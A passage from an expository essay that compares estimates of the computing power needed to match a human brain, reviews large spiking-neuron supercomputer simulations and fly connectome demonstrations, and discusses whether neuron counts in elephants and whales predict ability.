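
This covers only the synapses. Carlsmith made a separate estimate for the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. A simple threshold model takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about a million. Carlsmith assumes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, which again gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

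Learning and the brain's other kinds of signal, such as chemicals that drift between cells, would add to the total. Carlsmith guessed that they would not add much, since most are slower, rarer or less precise than ordinary signals between neurons. But he described learning as a significant source of uncertainty.

### Carlsmith's other methods and his conclusion

Carlsmith called this the mechanistic method and trusted it most, but he compared it with three others.

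The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the sheet of neurons at the back of the eye. He assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do that with 10^9 calculations per second. He multiplied this by about 100,000 to get 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

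The retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and signalling that something expected has failed to appear. Scaling from the retina to the brain is also doubtful. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), puts the brain at a thousand to a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina figure could therefore imply 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately may need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 for the brain. But a network may use far more operations than the retina's job requires, so Carlsmith treated these higher figures as weak evidence.

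He had similar doubts about estimates based on the visual cortex. An efficient image-recognition network needs about 10^9 FLOPs per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten pictures per second that people can recognise. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling by neuron count would give only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the visual cortex does much more than recognise images, and nobody knows how much to raise the estimate to account for its other work.

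The limit method uses the Landauer limit and the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers pass information around. The research group AI Impacts estimated how many connections the brain's signals cross per second, then looked at how many FLOP/s computers with similar communication speeds perform. Its estimate was about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith had not checked it closely.

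Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. A graphics chip costing about $10,000 in 2020 could do 10^14 FLOP/s, and the billion-dollar Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do 4 × 10^17. If he was right, fast enough hardware probably already existed.

Carlsmith warned against concluding that AI as capable as a brain was close. His estimate assumes "the right software, which may be very hard to create". It also covers only the compute needed to run an existing system, and training one can take vastly more. One image-recognition network needs about 10^10 FLOPs to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train. He also assumed that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, so meeting his figures doesn't guarantee that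 a machine is adequate.

### Kurzweil, Dettmers and Byrnes

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the figure of 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he counted 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, and assumed that each connection can act 200 times per second. The product is 2 × 10^16, which he rounded down. But 200 times per second is a maximum, and the average rate is far lower. At Carlsmith's rates, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections would carry only 10^13 to 10^14 signals per second.

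Dettmers reached about 10^21 FLOP/s, and thought even that too low. He argued that a single neuron resembles an entire convolutional network. His main reason was that dendrites, the branches that carry most of a neuron's incoming synapses, can produce electrical spikes of their own. Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, wrote out the multiplication behind the headline figure:

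8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10^21

As Byrnes reads it, the formula updates each of 86 billion neurons 200 times per second. Each update pairs every one of the neuron's 10,000 synapses with every one of its 250 dendritic branches. For each pair, the formula counts one operation for every combination of the synapse's last five states and the branch's last five states.

Byrnes objected that most of these pairs don't interact directly. A synapse sits on one branch and affects other branches only as part of a combined signal. A sensible program would process the synapses and then the branches, so Dettmers should have added 10,000 and 250 instead of multiplying them. This change cuts the estimate by a factor of more than 200. The program could also keep a running record of each neuron's state, which would remove most of the factor of 25 for past states. Most synapses are silent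 at any given moment, which cuts the estimate by another factor of about ten. Altogether, Byrnes thought Dettmers's figure was about 50,000 times too high. He asked readers not to treat the corrected number as his own estimate, since he was only arguing against Dettmers's.

These corrections are convincing, but they do not address another of Dettmers's arguments. His estimate left out protein signalling, changes in gene activity, and the brain's non-neuronal cells, all of which he believed process information. If a computer has to reproduce these in detail, even 10^21 could be too low. But they could matter to the cell without a computer having to reproduce them at that level of detail.

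In 2023, Byrnes argued for a low figure. He put the number of signals arriving at synapses at 10^13 to 10^14 per second and thought one FLOP for each was plenty. He then suggested dividing the result by perhaps 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods could run them directly without simulating neurons, though he admitted that he had not justified that number. He called 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound", and gave a 75% chance that a single 2023 gaming computer could run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, if someone knew how to write it.

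The estimates based on synapses have the same structure, so it is easy to see where they part.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals or updates per second | Operations each time | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, before his further reduction | 10^14 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, high case | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Dettmers | 8.6 × 10^14 | 200 | 6,250 | 10^21 |

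Many others have published figures near Kurzweil's or Carlsmith's. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most did the same multiplication with slightly different inputs. As Carlsmith noted, if the basic approach is wrong, none of these figures is a good guide.

### One operation or many?

Estimates differ partly because they make different assumptions about when the computer updates a synapse. Carlsmith counted operations only when a signal arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, often every millisecond, whether or not a signal has arrived. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, millisecond intervals require 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, a figure that must then be multiplied by the number of operations per update. The extra updates increase the computation required without necessarily making the program better at what brains do.

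It is harder to decide which biological details affect behaviour. Neuroscientists don't know what most of the brain's circuits are for, so they can't easily test whether a simplified model does the same job. Better measurements alone might not solve this. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor. They could record and manipulate every part of it, but still couldn't use those methods to explain how it processed information.

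Where researchers know what a circuit is for, simple models have sometimes been enough. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects. Its electrical behaviour is complicated, but researchers think it carries out a few mathematical steps, including a multiplication, that a computer could do directly. In a crab's stomach, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that control the muscles. Very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties give much the same rhythm, so a model would not have to copy any one combination exactly.

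Carlsmith acknowledged that researchers may have explained these circuits first because they were simple. He also observed that some experts accept a simple model until someone shows that it fails, while others assume that every detail matters unless proven otherwise. Because the evidence is so thin, an expert's starting assumption largely determines whether they prefer a low or a high figure.

### Do dendrites compute?

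Dendrites do more than carry signals to the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, they produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell bodies. Researchers disagree about how much this adds to the computation a model requires.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of Anthropic, suggested to Carlsmith that modeling dendrites adds little computation. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, a model without dendrites uses 1,000 FLOPs to add up the inputs and perhaps 10 more to apply a threshold-like function to the total. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, and then combining the results raises the total only from 1,010 FLOPs to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these functions than there are inputs, so even an extreme case takes only about 11 times as many FLOPs as the model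 without dendrites.

The comparison assumes that both models process every input at every time step. Carlsmith's budget does not assume this, and he recognized that the difference weakens the argument. At one signal per second per synapse, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives on average one signal per millisecond. A model that recalculates 100 branches every millisecond would then do at least 100 operations for each signal.

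David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the complexity of a single neuron by how large an artificial network had to be to imitate it. They fed random patterns of signals into a detailed computer model, with 1,278 inputs, of a large neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, and recorded its voltage and spikes. They then trained artificial networks to predict both from the inputs alone.

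Imitating the neuron accurately took a network of seven layers with 128 units each, or 896 units. The network predicted spikes to the millisecond. When a moment when the neuron fired was compared with one when it did not, the network gave the first a higher probability of a spike 99% of the time. It also accounted for about 95% of the variation in voltage. By comparison, one artificial unit is enough to imitate a simple threshold model of a neuron, according to *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023).

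Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let current through only if the voltage around them has already risen, so signals that arrive close together on the same branch reinforce each other. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate it. The final version of their study appeared in Neuron in 2021.

Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network does about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond of activity. That comes to 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, slightly more than Dettmers's estimate.

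But the size of a network that succeeds is only an upper limit on the size needed, as Beniaguev and his colleagues recognised. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) matched the spikes of the same kind of detailed model with a few thousand parameters instead of millions. Its artificial neuron keeps a slowly fading memory of past inputs, whereas each layer of the seven-layer network reprocesses the previous 35 milliseconds at every step. Byrnes had objected to the same kind of waste in Dettmers's formula.

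If the smaller model has 5,000 parameters and uses each once per millisecond, it needs roughly 10^7 FLOP/s. Modeling every neuron in the brain this way would take about 10^18 FLOP/s, while modeling only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex would take 1.6 × 10^17. The cortex-only figure is more reasonable, since a granule cell with 15 inputs doesn't need such an elaborate model. That figure is also close to the top of Carlsmith's range.

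A neuron that is hard to predict may not be good at any task. Carlsmith gave the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's computations. Beniaguev and his colleagues therefore proposed teaching a single neuron a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, as a better test. Paul Christiano, another of Carlsmith's advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

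Segev, London and others have since tried something similar in simulation, training the synapses of a modelled rat neuron until it could classify images and sounds much more accurately than simple threshold models could (*What can a neuron compute*, 2026). It also learned to tell whether ten bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, which no single threshold unit can do. This is good evidence that one neuron could do more than add up its inputs. It doesn't show that real neurons learn this way, and it gives little support to figures like 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, since nine simple logic gates can solve the ten-bit problem.

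Human neurons may be more complex than the rat neurons used in most of this work. In July 2026 Ido Aizenbud, Segev and colleagues published a comparison of 12 modelled human neurons with 12 from rats. This time the researchers kept the network the same size, with three layers of 128 units, and measured how well it imitated each neuron. Eric Dolan (2026) described the study for general readers in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*.

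They turned the result into a Functional Complexity Index, whose formula is on their data page, *FCI neuron TCNs*. It uses the same measure of accuracy as before, the proportion of times the network correctly picks out the moment when the neuron fired. A neuron scores 1 if the network is right 90% of the time, 0.5 if it is right 99% of the time, and 0 at 99.9%. Human neurons scored significantly higher. The preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes this mainly to the larger area and different branching of human dendrites and to stronger effects from NMDA receptors. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (2026) gives the total dendrite length of one type of cortical neuron as 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents.

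The index ranks neurons by how badly a fixed network imitates them, so nobody can convert it into FLOP/s. If all this detail affects behaviour, the study is a reason to raise estimates based on rat neurons, but it doesn't indicate by how much. The study also compares models of neurons, and researchers cannot yet check those models by controlling all the inputs to a living neuron.

### What peak speed leaves out

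The computer's speed in the comparison also depends on how it is measured. Supercomputer rankings use the LINPACK test, which measures the speed of arithmetic on large, full tables of numbers. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, the fastest in the world when Dettmers wrote, reached about 34 × 10^15 FLOP/s on this test. Dettmers put its speed in practical applications at 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than a fiftieth of that. Much of the gap comes from processors waiting for data.

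This may affect brain-like programs more than most. Byrnes based his claim about gaming computers on the RTX 4090, a graphics card with a peak speed of about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Jacob Cannell, who had argued that the brain is close to a practical limit on efficiency, replied in the comments on Byrnes's post that the card reaches such speeds only on tables with few zeros. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, so a table of the brain's connections is mostly zeros, and the card would have to process those too. Cannell estimated that running the brain's circuits this way would take about 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

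The card would also be short of memory. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses fill 100 terabytes, more than 4,000 times what the card can hold. If each operation needs a new byte from memory, the computer has to fetch 10^14 bytes per second, and the card can fetch only 10^12. It would take 100 cards to fetch data that quickly, even though one card is almost fast enough at arithmetic.

Byrnes answered that a program would not need to store every synapse, because the brain holds much less information than its synapses have room for. He first guessed that it holds at most 10 gigabytes, then raised the limit to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Cannell thought that storing the information so compactly would make it slower to use. They were partly answering different questions, since Cannell was estimating what it takes to run the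 brain's own wiring on a graphics card, while Byrnes was estimating what it takes to run some program with the same abilities.

### Enough for one method

Even with a perfect count, the result would be an estimate of the computing speed that is enough to copy the brain's way of working. Carlsmith compared the problem to planning a bridge when the only existing one has 100,000 bricks. The old bridge shows 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

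Copying a machine part by part can be extremely wasteful. Byrnes gave the example of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop could multiply them directly, or it could simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which would take vastly longer. He later added the real case of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly struggled to make the games run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer. Less faithful imitations had run the same games well enough to play on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

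Carlsmith noted that counting parts can also overstate the capacity of human-built computers. The RTX 4090 has about 76 billion transistors, each of which can switch about 2.5 billion times per second. If one in ten switches on each cycle, and each switch is counted as one FLOP, as each signal is in the low estimate for the brain, the estimate for the card would be about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, more than 200,000 times its real peak speed. Nobody knows whether the estimate for the brain is too high in the same way, because nobody knows how many signals the brain needs for one useful step of thought.

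The synapse count doesn't limit what machines can do, either. A pocket calculator performs far fewer operations per second than even the lowest estimate for the brain, but it multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than almost anyone.

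## Supercomputer simulations with as many synapses as a brain

If the number of synapses alone determined what a brain can do, a computer model with as many synapses as a person should have some of a person's abilities. In 2026 a team in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the low end of the range for a human brain. The team reported patterns of firing but no abilities, which counts against that idea. The result isn't evidence that machines can't think, because the model's connection strengths were random and nobody gave it a task.

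### How a spiking simulation works

Neurons in these models send brief pulses, or spikes, as real neurons do. The program divides time into short steps, often of one millisecond, and repeats the same cycle at each step:

1. Update every neuron's voltage and note which neurons have reached the threshold for firing.
2. Deliver a spike from each of those neurons to all the neurons it connects to.
3. Update the strengths of the synapses, if the model includes learning.

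The models with the most neurons calculate the voltage with a simple formula known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − V₀) + I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage and I is the incoming current. The constants C and g describe how the cell stores charge and how fast it leaks. Suppose a neuron fires at 20 millivolts above rest and loses 5% of any excess voltage each millisecond. If incoming signals add 2 millivolts per millisecond, it fires on the 14th step. If they add only 0.8, the voltage levels off at 16 millivolts above rest, where the leak cancels the input, and the neuron never fires. After a spike, the program resets the voltage and briefly prevents the neuron from firing again.

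To deliver a spike, the program looks up the neuron's targets and adds current to each one according to the strength of the synapse. The current fades over the following milliseconds. Some models also delay the spike to account for its travel time along a nerve fibre. A learning rule might strengthen a synapse whenever its signal arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, but the human-scale models leave learning out.

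### Why arithmetic is not the bottleneck

Passing one spike across one synapse takes little more than an addition, but the computer must first fetch the synapse's target and strength from memory. *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, reports that each synapse between excitatory neurons, the kind that push other neurons towards firing, used 24 bytes of memory. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would fill 2.4 million gigabytes. Only a small, scattered fraction of the synapses is active at any step, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

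Communication is just as difficult. A supercomputer divides the neurons among thousands of machines, called nodes, and the neurons that a given neuron signals may be on many of them. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this traffic in the 100-trillion-synapse model. The average message was 357 bytes, and sending messages that small one at a time would use about 4% of a network link's capacity. Links approach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. Each of the program's roughly 295,000 parallel processes also had to communicate with about 19,000 others on average.

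Their program, CerebroSim, groups messages that are going the same way and passes them from node to node. It also sends spikes while calculating other things. This is possible because a spike in the model takes an average of 76 time steps to travel along a nerve fibre to its target. These changes made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication software.

Even so, CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly 1% of its nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) likewise identified communication between nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. A computer's peak speed is therefore a poor guide to how large a brain model it can run, as Jacob Cannell had argued about graphics cards.

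### From the K computer to LineShine

The largest simulations differ in how much biological detail they include, as well as in size.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 40 minutes |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 seconds |
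| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | up to 32 seconds |
| Proposed network for JUPITER, 2025 | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Full machine | Size estimated, not run |
| CerebroSim on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Not stated |

The K computer team connected the simulated neurons at random. RIKEN said the run was meant to test the software and the machine, not to provide new insight into the brain. The team therefore had no biological result to check, and the network had no task.

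The Digital Brain was a more serious attempt to represent a particular brain. Lu, Du and colleagues started from scans of one member of the team (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022; final version 2024). They divided his brain into about 24,000 small blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used a scan that traces nerve fibres to set how likely neurons in one block were to connect to neurons in another.

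They then adjusted the model to match the same man's functional MRI (fMRI) signal, which uses blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Trillions of synaptic strengths could not be fitted individually to such data, so the team drew the strengths for neurons of the same type in the same block from a shared distribution. They fitted a version with 200 million neurons and applied the results to the full network. At rest, the model's signal had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real one. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had tuned the model to follow that same signal.

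They also described a visual task in which the man looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. Nobody knows how to convert an image into the right pattern of spikes across a human brain, so the researchers used his scans as input instead of the pictures. From the scans they worked out the activity in his primary visual cortex, then put that activity into the model and let it spread. The resulting signal had an average correlation of 0.53 with his real brain activity, and about 0.35 in the brainstem.

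To get ratings from the model, Lu and colleagues trained a separate formula on the man's brain activity and ratings, then applied it to the model's activity. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ones, which accounts for about a third of their variation. This suggests that signals spread through the model somewhat as they do through a brain. But the man's visual cortex had already processed the pictures, and the formula, rather than the model, turned the resulting activity into ratings.

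The mouse cortex simulation has far fewer neurons but much more detail. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), it covers 86 connected brain regions and uses data from the Allen Institute on real cells and their connections. It models each neuron as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, so it can represent some of what dendrites do.

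This detail requires so much arithmetic that the mouse simulation, with less than 1/3,000 as many synapses as a human brain, occupied most of Fugaku. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the simulation. If that speed and the 32-second figure describe the same run, each neuron took about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per simulated second, about 26,000 times what Carlsmith allowed for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron.

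The simulated cortex had no task, and the Allen Institute described its state as resting. Anton Arkhipov, who led the institute's side of the project, told GeekWire that the simulation lacked learning, detailed sensory input and the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. He thought Fugaku could hold a model of an entire macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons. But he cautioned that a brain simulation can run successfully and still be incomplete or wrong.

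The figures for JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, are projections. Golosio and colleagues' largest run of this kind had 230 million randomly connected neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 graphics chips of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. To estimate what larger machines could hold, they had a few processes each build their share of a much larger network, without running it. Futurism reported that a Jülich team led by Markus Diesmann, who also led the K computer simulation, was aiming for the scale of the entire human brain. The published projection has about as many neurons as the cortex, which is less than a quarter of the brain's total.

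Golosio and colleagues also ran a more realistic model of 32 areas of the macaque cortex involved in vision, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. Each simulated second took about 15 seconds to compute. They checked that the model's firing statistics matched those from an earlier version of their software. This is a good test of the new code, but it doesn't show whether the model resembles a monkey's brain. The model simulated resting activity, so it did not have to recognise anything.

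CerebroSim is the first model in the table to have run with 100 trillion synapses. It ran for about 48 minutes on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, but Feng and colleagues did not state how much brain time this covered, so its slowdown is unknown. As evidence of biological behaviour, they plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from an area that handles touch, under "normal" and "epilepsy" settings. Firing was steadier in the normal version and more clustered in the epileptic one. They did not compare either version with recordings from patients, and they acknowledged an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals.

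### What the largest models lack

Nobody has measured the wiring of a human brain neuron by neuron. In the Digital Brain, only 0.72% of the pairs of different blocks had a measured connection. That gives about 4 million measured values for 47.8 trillion synapses, or one for every 12 million synapses. The scan also can't determine which way signals travel along a fibre. It may show that two areas are connected, but the program has to choose which of the millions of neurons in each area to connect.

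The strengths of those connections are also missing. CerebroSim draws them at random, which lets it save memory. A computer's random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, so the program can discard a neuron's synapses and generate the same ones again each time the neuron fires. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original.

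The method works because CerebroSim's individual synapses contain no information worth keeping. A person's synaptic strengths hold much of what that person has learned, and a short starting number could not reproduce them. CerebroSim therefore matches a brain in the number of synapses but not in the information they store.

Even a newborn baby, which has learned very little, starts with wiring that evolution has shaped, and its synapses change with experience. Neither the Digital Brain nor CerebroSim includes learning. Feng and colleagues left it out because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set reliable rules for the whole brain. Adding it would also require them to store the synapse strengths that changed, which would use up much of the computer memory they had saved.

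These models also have no body and almost no input. CerebroSim's neurons receive random background signals, but no images, sounds or words, and their output isn't connected to an arm or a voice. Even if such a network had some ability, the simulation would not reveal it. Nobody has tested whether it can think, so it can't be said to have failed.

Artificial neural networks are a cleaner comparison. Before training, a language model's parameters are mostly random numbers, so it outputs gibberish. Training changes the parameters' values, and the model can then write an essay with the same number of parameters on the same hardware. An untrained model's gibberish is therefore not proof that the hardware could never run a program that writes.

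Some researchers are modeling the brain without trying to fill in the missing synapses. A Stanford team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

### Small brains with measured wiring

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of its wiring in 1986. Any laptop can simulate a network of that size, so computing power stopped being the obstacle to understanding it long ago.

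A wiring map, or connectome, doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. It shows which neurons connect and roughly how many contacts they have, but not how each neuron responds to its inputs or how its synapses change. Researchers have to add information or make assumptions about the types of neurons and the signals they send, according to an article on connectome simulations in The Transmitter.

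Such additions have already produced a useful simulation of the fruit fly's brain. Researchers combined a map of the fly's wiring with predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. When they simulated the fly's response to taste, the model activated neurons that biologists already knew were involved. A map of the female fly's brain, completed in 2024, covers about 139,000 neurons. CerebroSim has about 600,000 times as many, but nobody has shown that it responds correctly to any stimulus.

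In September 2026, researchers at Google Research, the Janelia Research Campus and elsewhere released a map of the male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google Research counted more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. According to Janelia, the map shows the complete circuitry linking the senses to behaviour, so a programmer can follow a path from an eye to the neurons that drive the legs.

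### Flies that play video games

Programmers soon connected the male fly's map to video games. On 8 September, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that people were training the map to play Super Mario 64 and the shooting game Doom. Another demonstration seemed to show a fly playing Beat Saber, in which players slice moving blocks in time to music.

In the Doom project, according to the software engineer Alex Wormuth, quoted in Gizmodo (2026), each picture from the game stimulates the simulated fly's sensory neurons, and the program translates the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells as a learning signal. Wormuth had to design the translations from pictures to neurons and from neurons to controls, because a fly has no neurons for pressing buttons. He presented the project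 as an attempt to find out whether the fly would learn, not as a fly brain that could already play.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that most of those whose source he could find did not demonstrate a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber programmer had acknowledged that the system was overtrained on a single music track and did not work on others. The system made little use of what the simulated fly saw, and its skill came almost entirely from added training, which had fitted it to one sequence of blocks.

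The share is harder to determine for the other games. One way to measure it would be to shuffle the fly's connections at random, repeat the training and compare the scores. If the shuffled network played equally well, the fly's particular wiring would have contributed nothing.

Training can make a simulated fly walk using a network based on a worm's wiring. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a network based on the *C. elegans* connectome to a simulated fly's body through a second, trainable network. They kept the worm network fixed, with estimated properties for its neurons. Through trial and error, the trainable network learned to turn the worm network's activity into the movements of a walking fly.

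Worms have no legs, so the added network, not the worm's wiring, must have supplied the ability to walk on six. Convincing behavior in a simulated animal is therefore weak evidence that its connectome is responsible, especially if a flexible trained network connects the connectome to the body. The taste simulation is better evidence because researchers compared activity within the fly's own circuits with what they already knew about those circuits.

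### What the simulations show about hardware

Between 2013 and 2026, the largest of these networks grew from about 10 trillion synapses to 100 trillion. Hardware can now run a network with as many simple synapses as the low estimate for a human brain. If the true number is 1,000 trillion, engineers would need a much larger machine. Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses per neuron required about nine times as much hardware.

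Speed is still a problem for this approach, particularly if the model has to learn from experience. The Digital Brain takes at least 65 seconds to simulate one second, so simulating ten years of a child's life would take at least 650 years. Arithmetic does not limit its speed, so a chip with higher peak arithmetic speed but no better memory or communication would help little.

CerebroSim's sustained speed was also about 24 times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain. The simulation demonstrated no abilities, which doesn't refute his estimate but illustrates how much it depends on his assumption of the right software.

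A failed simulation would be evidence against machine intelligence only if it included everything that computational theories of the mind consider important. Nobody can run such a simulation of a human brain today. If a model with measured wiring, measured synaptic strengths, realistic learning rules and a body still could not do what the animal it was modeled on does, researchers would have to consider whether they had left out some important detail inside the cells, or even whether Penrose was right that brains use physics no computer can reproduce.

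Copying a worm's nervous system is more realistic than copying a human brain. But forty years after biologists mapped the worm's 302 neurons, Brunton and colleagues still had to estimate how those neurons behave. This is a good reason to doubt that copying a human brain will be a quick route to AI, but it has little bearing on machines that learn their abilities through training.

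## Whether ability follows connection counts in animals and AI systems

The largest brain simulations had human-scale counts but were given no task, so they could not show whether a high count brings ability. Animals and trained AI systems are a better test because researchers can count their parts and watch them solve problems. Counts predict ability poorly across distant species and different designs, but better within a group of similar brains or a single neural network design.

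Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole elephant or crow brain, so the animal evidence consists of neuron counts. These are a fair substitute for connection counts only if neurons in different species have similar numbers of synapses, which they may not.

| Animal | Neurons | Abilities that researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion, about 16 billion of them in the cortex | Baseline for comparison |
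| African elephant | 257 billion, 5.6 billion of them in the cortex | Cooperation, recognising itself in a mirror |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37 billion in the cortex by one method, perhaps 3 billion by another | None |
| Parrots and songbirds | 136 million to 3.14 billion, depending on the species | Tool use, memory, judging quantities, following a gaze |
| Honeybee worker | 810,000 | Adding or subtracting one |

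### Elephants and the choice of what to count

Elephants have more neurons than people but do not outthink them, so the total number of neurons does not determine ability. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) examined the brain of one adult male African elephant. They cut half of it into 381 pieces and dissolved the tissue to count the neurons, the same method that produced the human figure of 86 billion. Doubling the result gave 257 billion neurons, three times the human number.

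The elephant's cerebellum held 97.5% of its brain's neurons. The elephant's cortex weighed twice as much as a person's but had only about a third as many neurons. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, whereas this elephant had 45. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues speculated that the extra ones help control the trunk, which has no bones or joints to restrict its movement.

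They concluded that the simplest explanation for human abilities is the number of neurons in the human cortex. Herculano-Houzel had correctly predicted that an elephant's cortex would have fewer neurons than a person's. But she had also proposed that the best guide to cognitive ability was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined, and by that measure the elephant is far ahead of people. There are good reasons to count only the cortex, since it does much of the brain's reasoning and planning, but this choice already relies on knowledge of what different parts of the brain do.

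Elephants' abilities are at least consistent with their cortical neuron count. A chimpanzee has 6 to 7 billion neurons in its cortex, slightly more than an elephant. Elephants cooperate, and some have recognised themselves in mirrors, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* rates them below chimpanzees at both mirror recognition and tool use.

### A disputed count in whales

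A study of whales seemed to refute the cortical version too. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, examined the brains of ten long-finned pilot whales killed in a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They counted neurons in samples of thin slices and used the counts to estimate the total. The neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, had an average of 37.2 billion neurons, nearly twice the human number by the same method. They concluded that the number of neurons in the neocortex does not explain why people have greater cognitive abilities than whales and dolphins.

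Mortensen and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew what pilot whales can do. Captive bottlenose dolphins have learned in tests to use symbols and to pick the smaller of two quantities, but nobody had counted the neurons in their neocortex. The comparison therefore combined a neuron count from pilot whales with evidence of ability from bottlenose dolphins.

The count itself is now in doubt. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, applied the dissolving method to a minke whale and found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex. An earlier study that used slices had estimated 12.8 billion. The new figure is close to what they expected from a formula for whales and their relatives, the even-toed hoofed mammals:

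cortical neurons = e^17.052 × (brain mass in grams)^0.6

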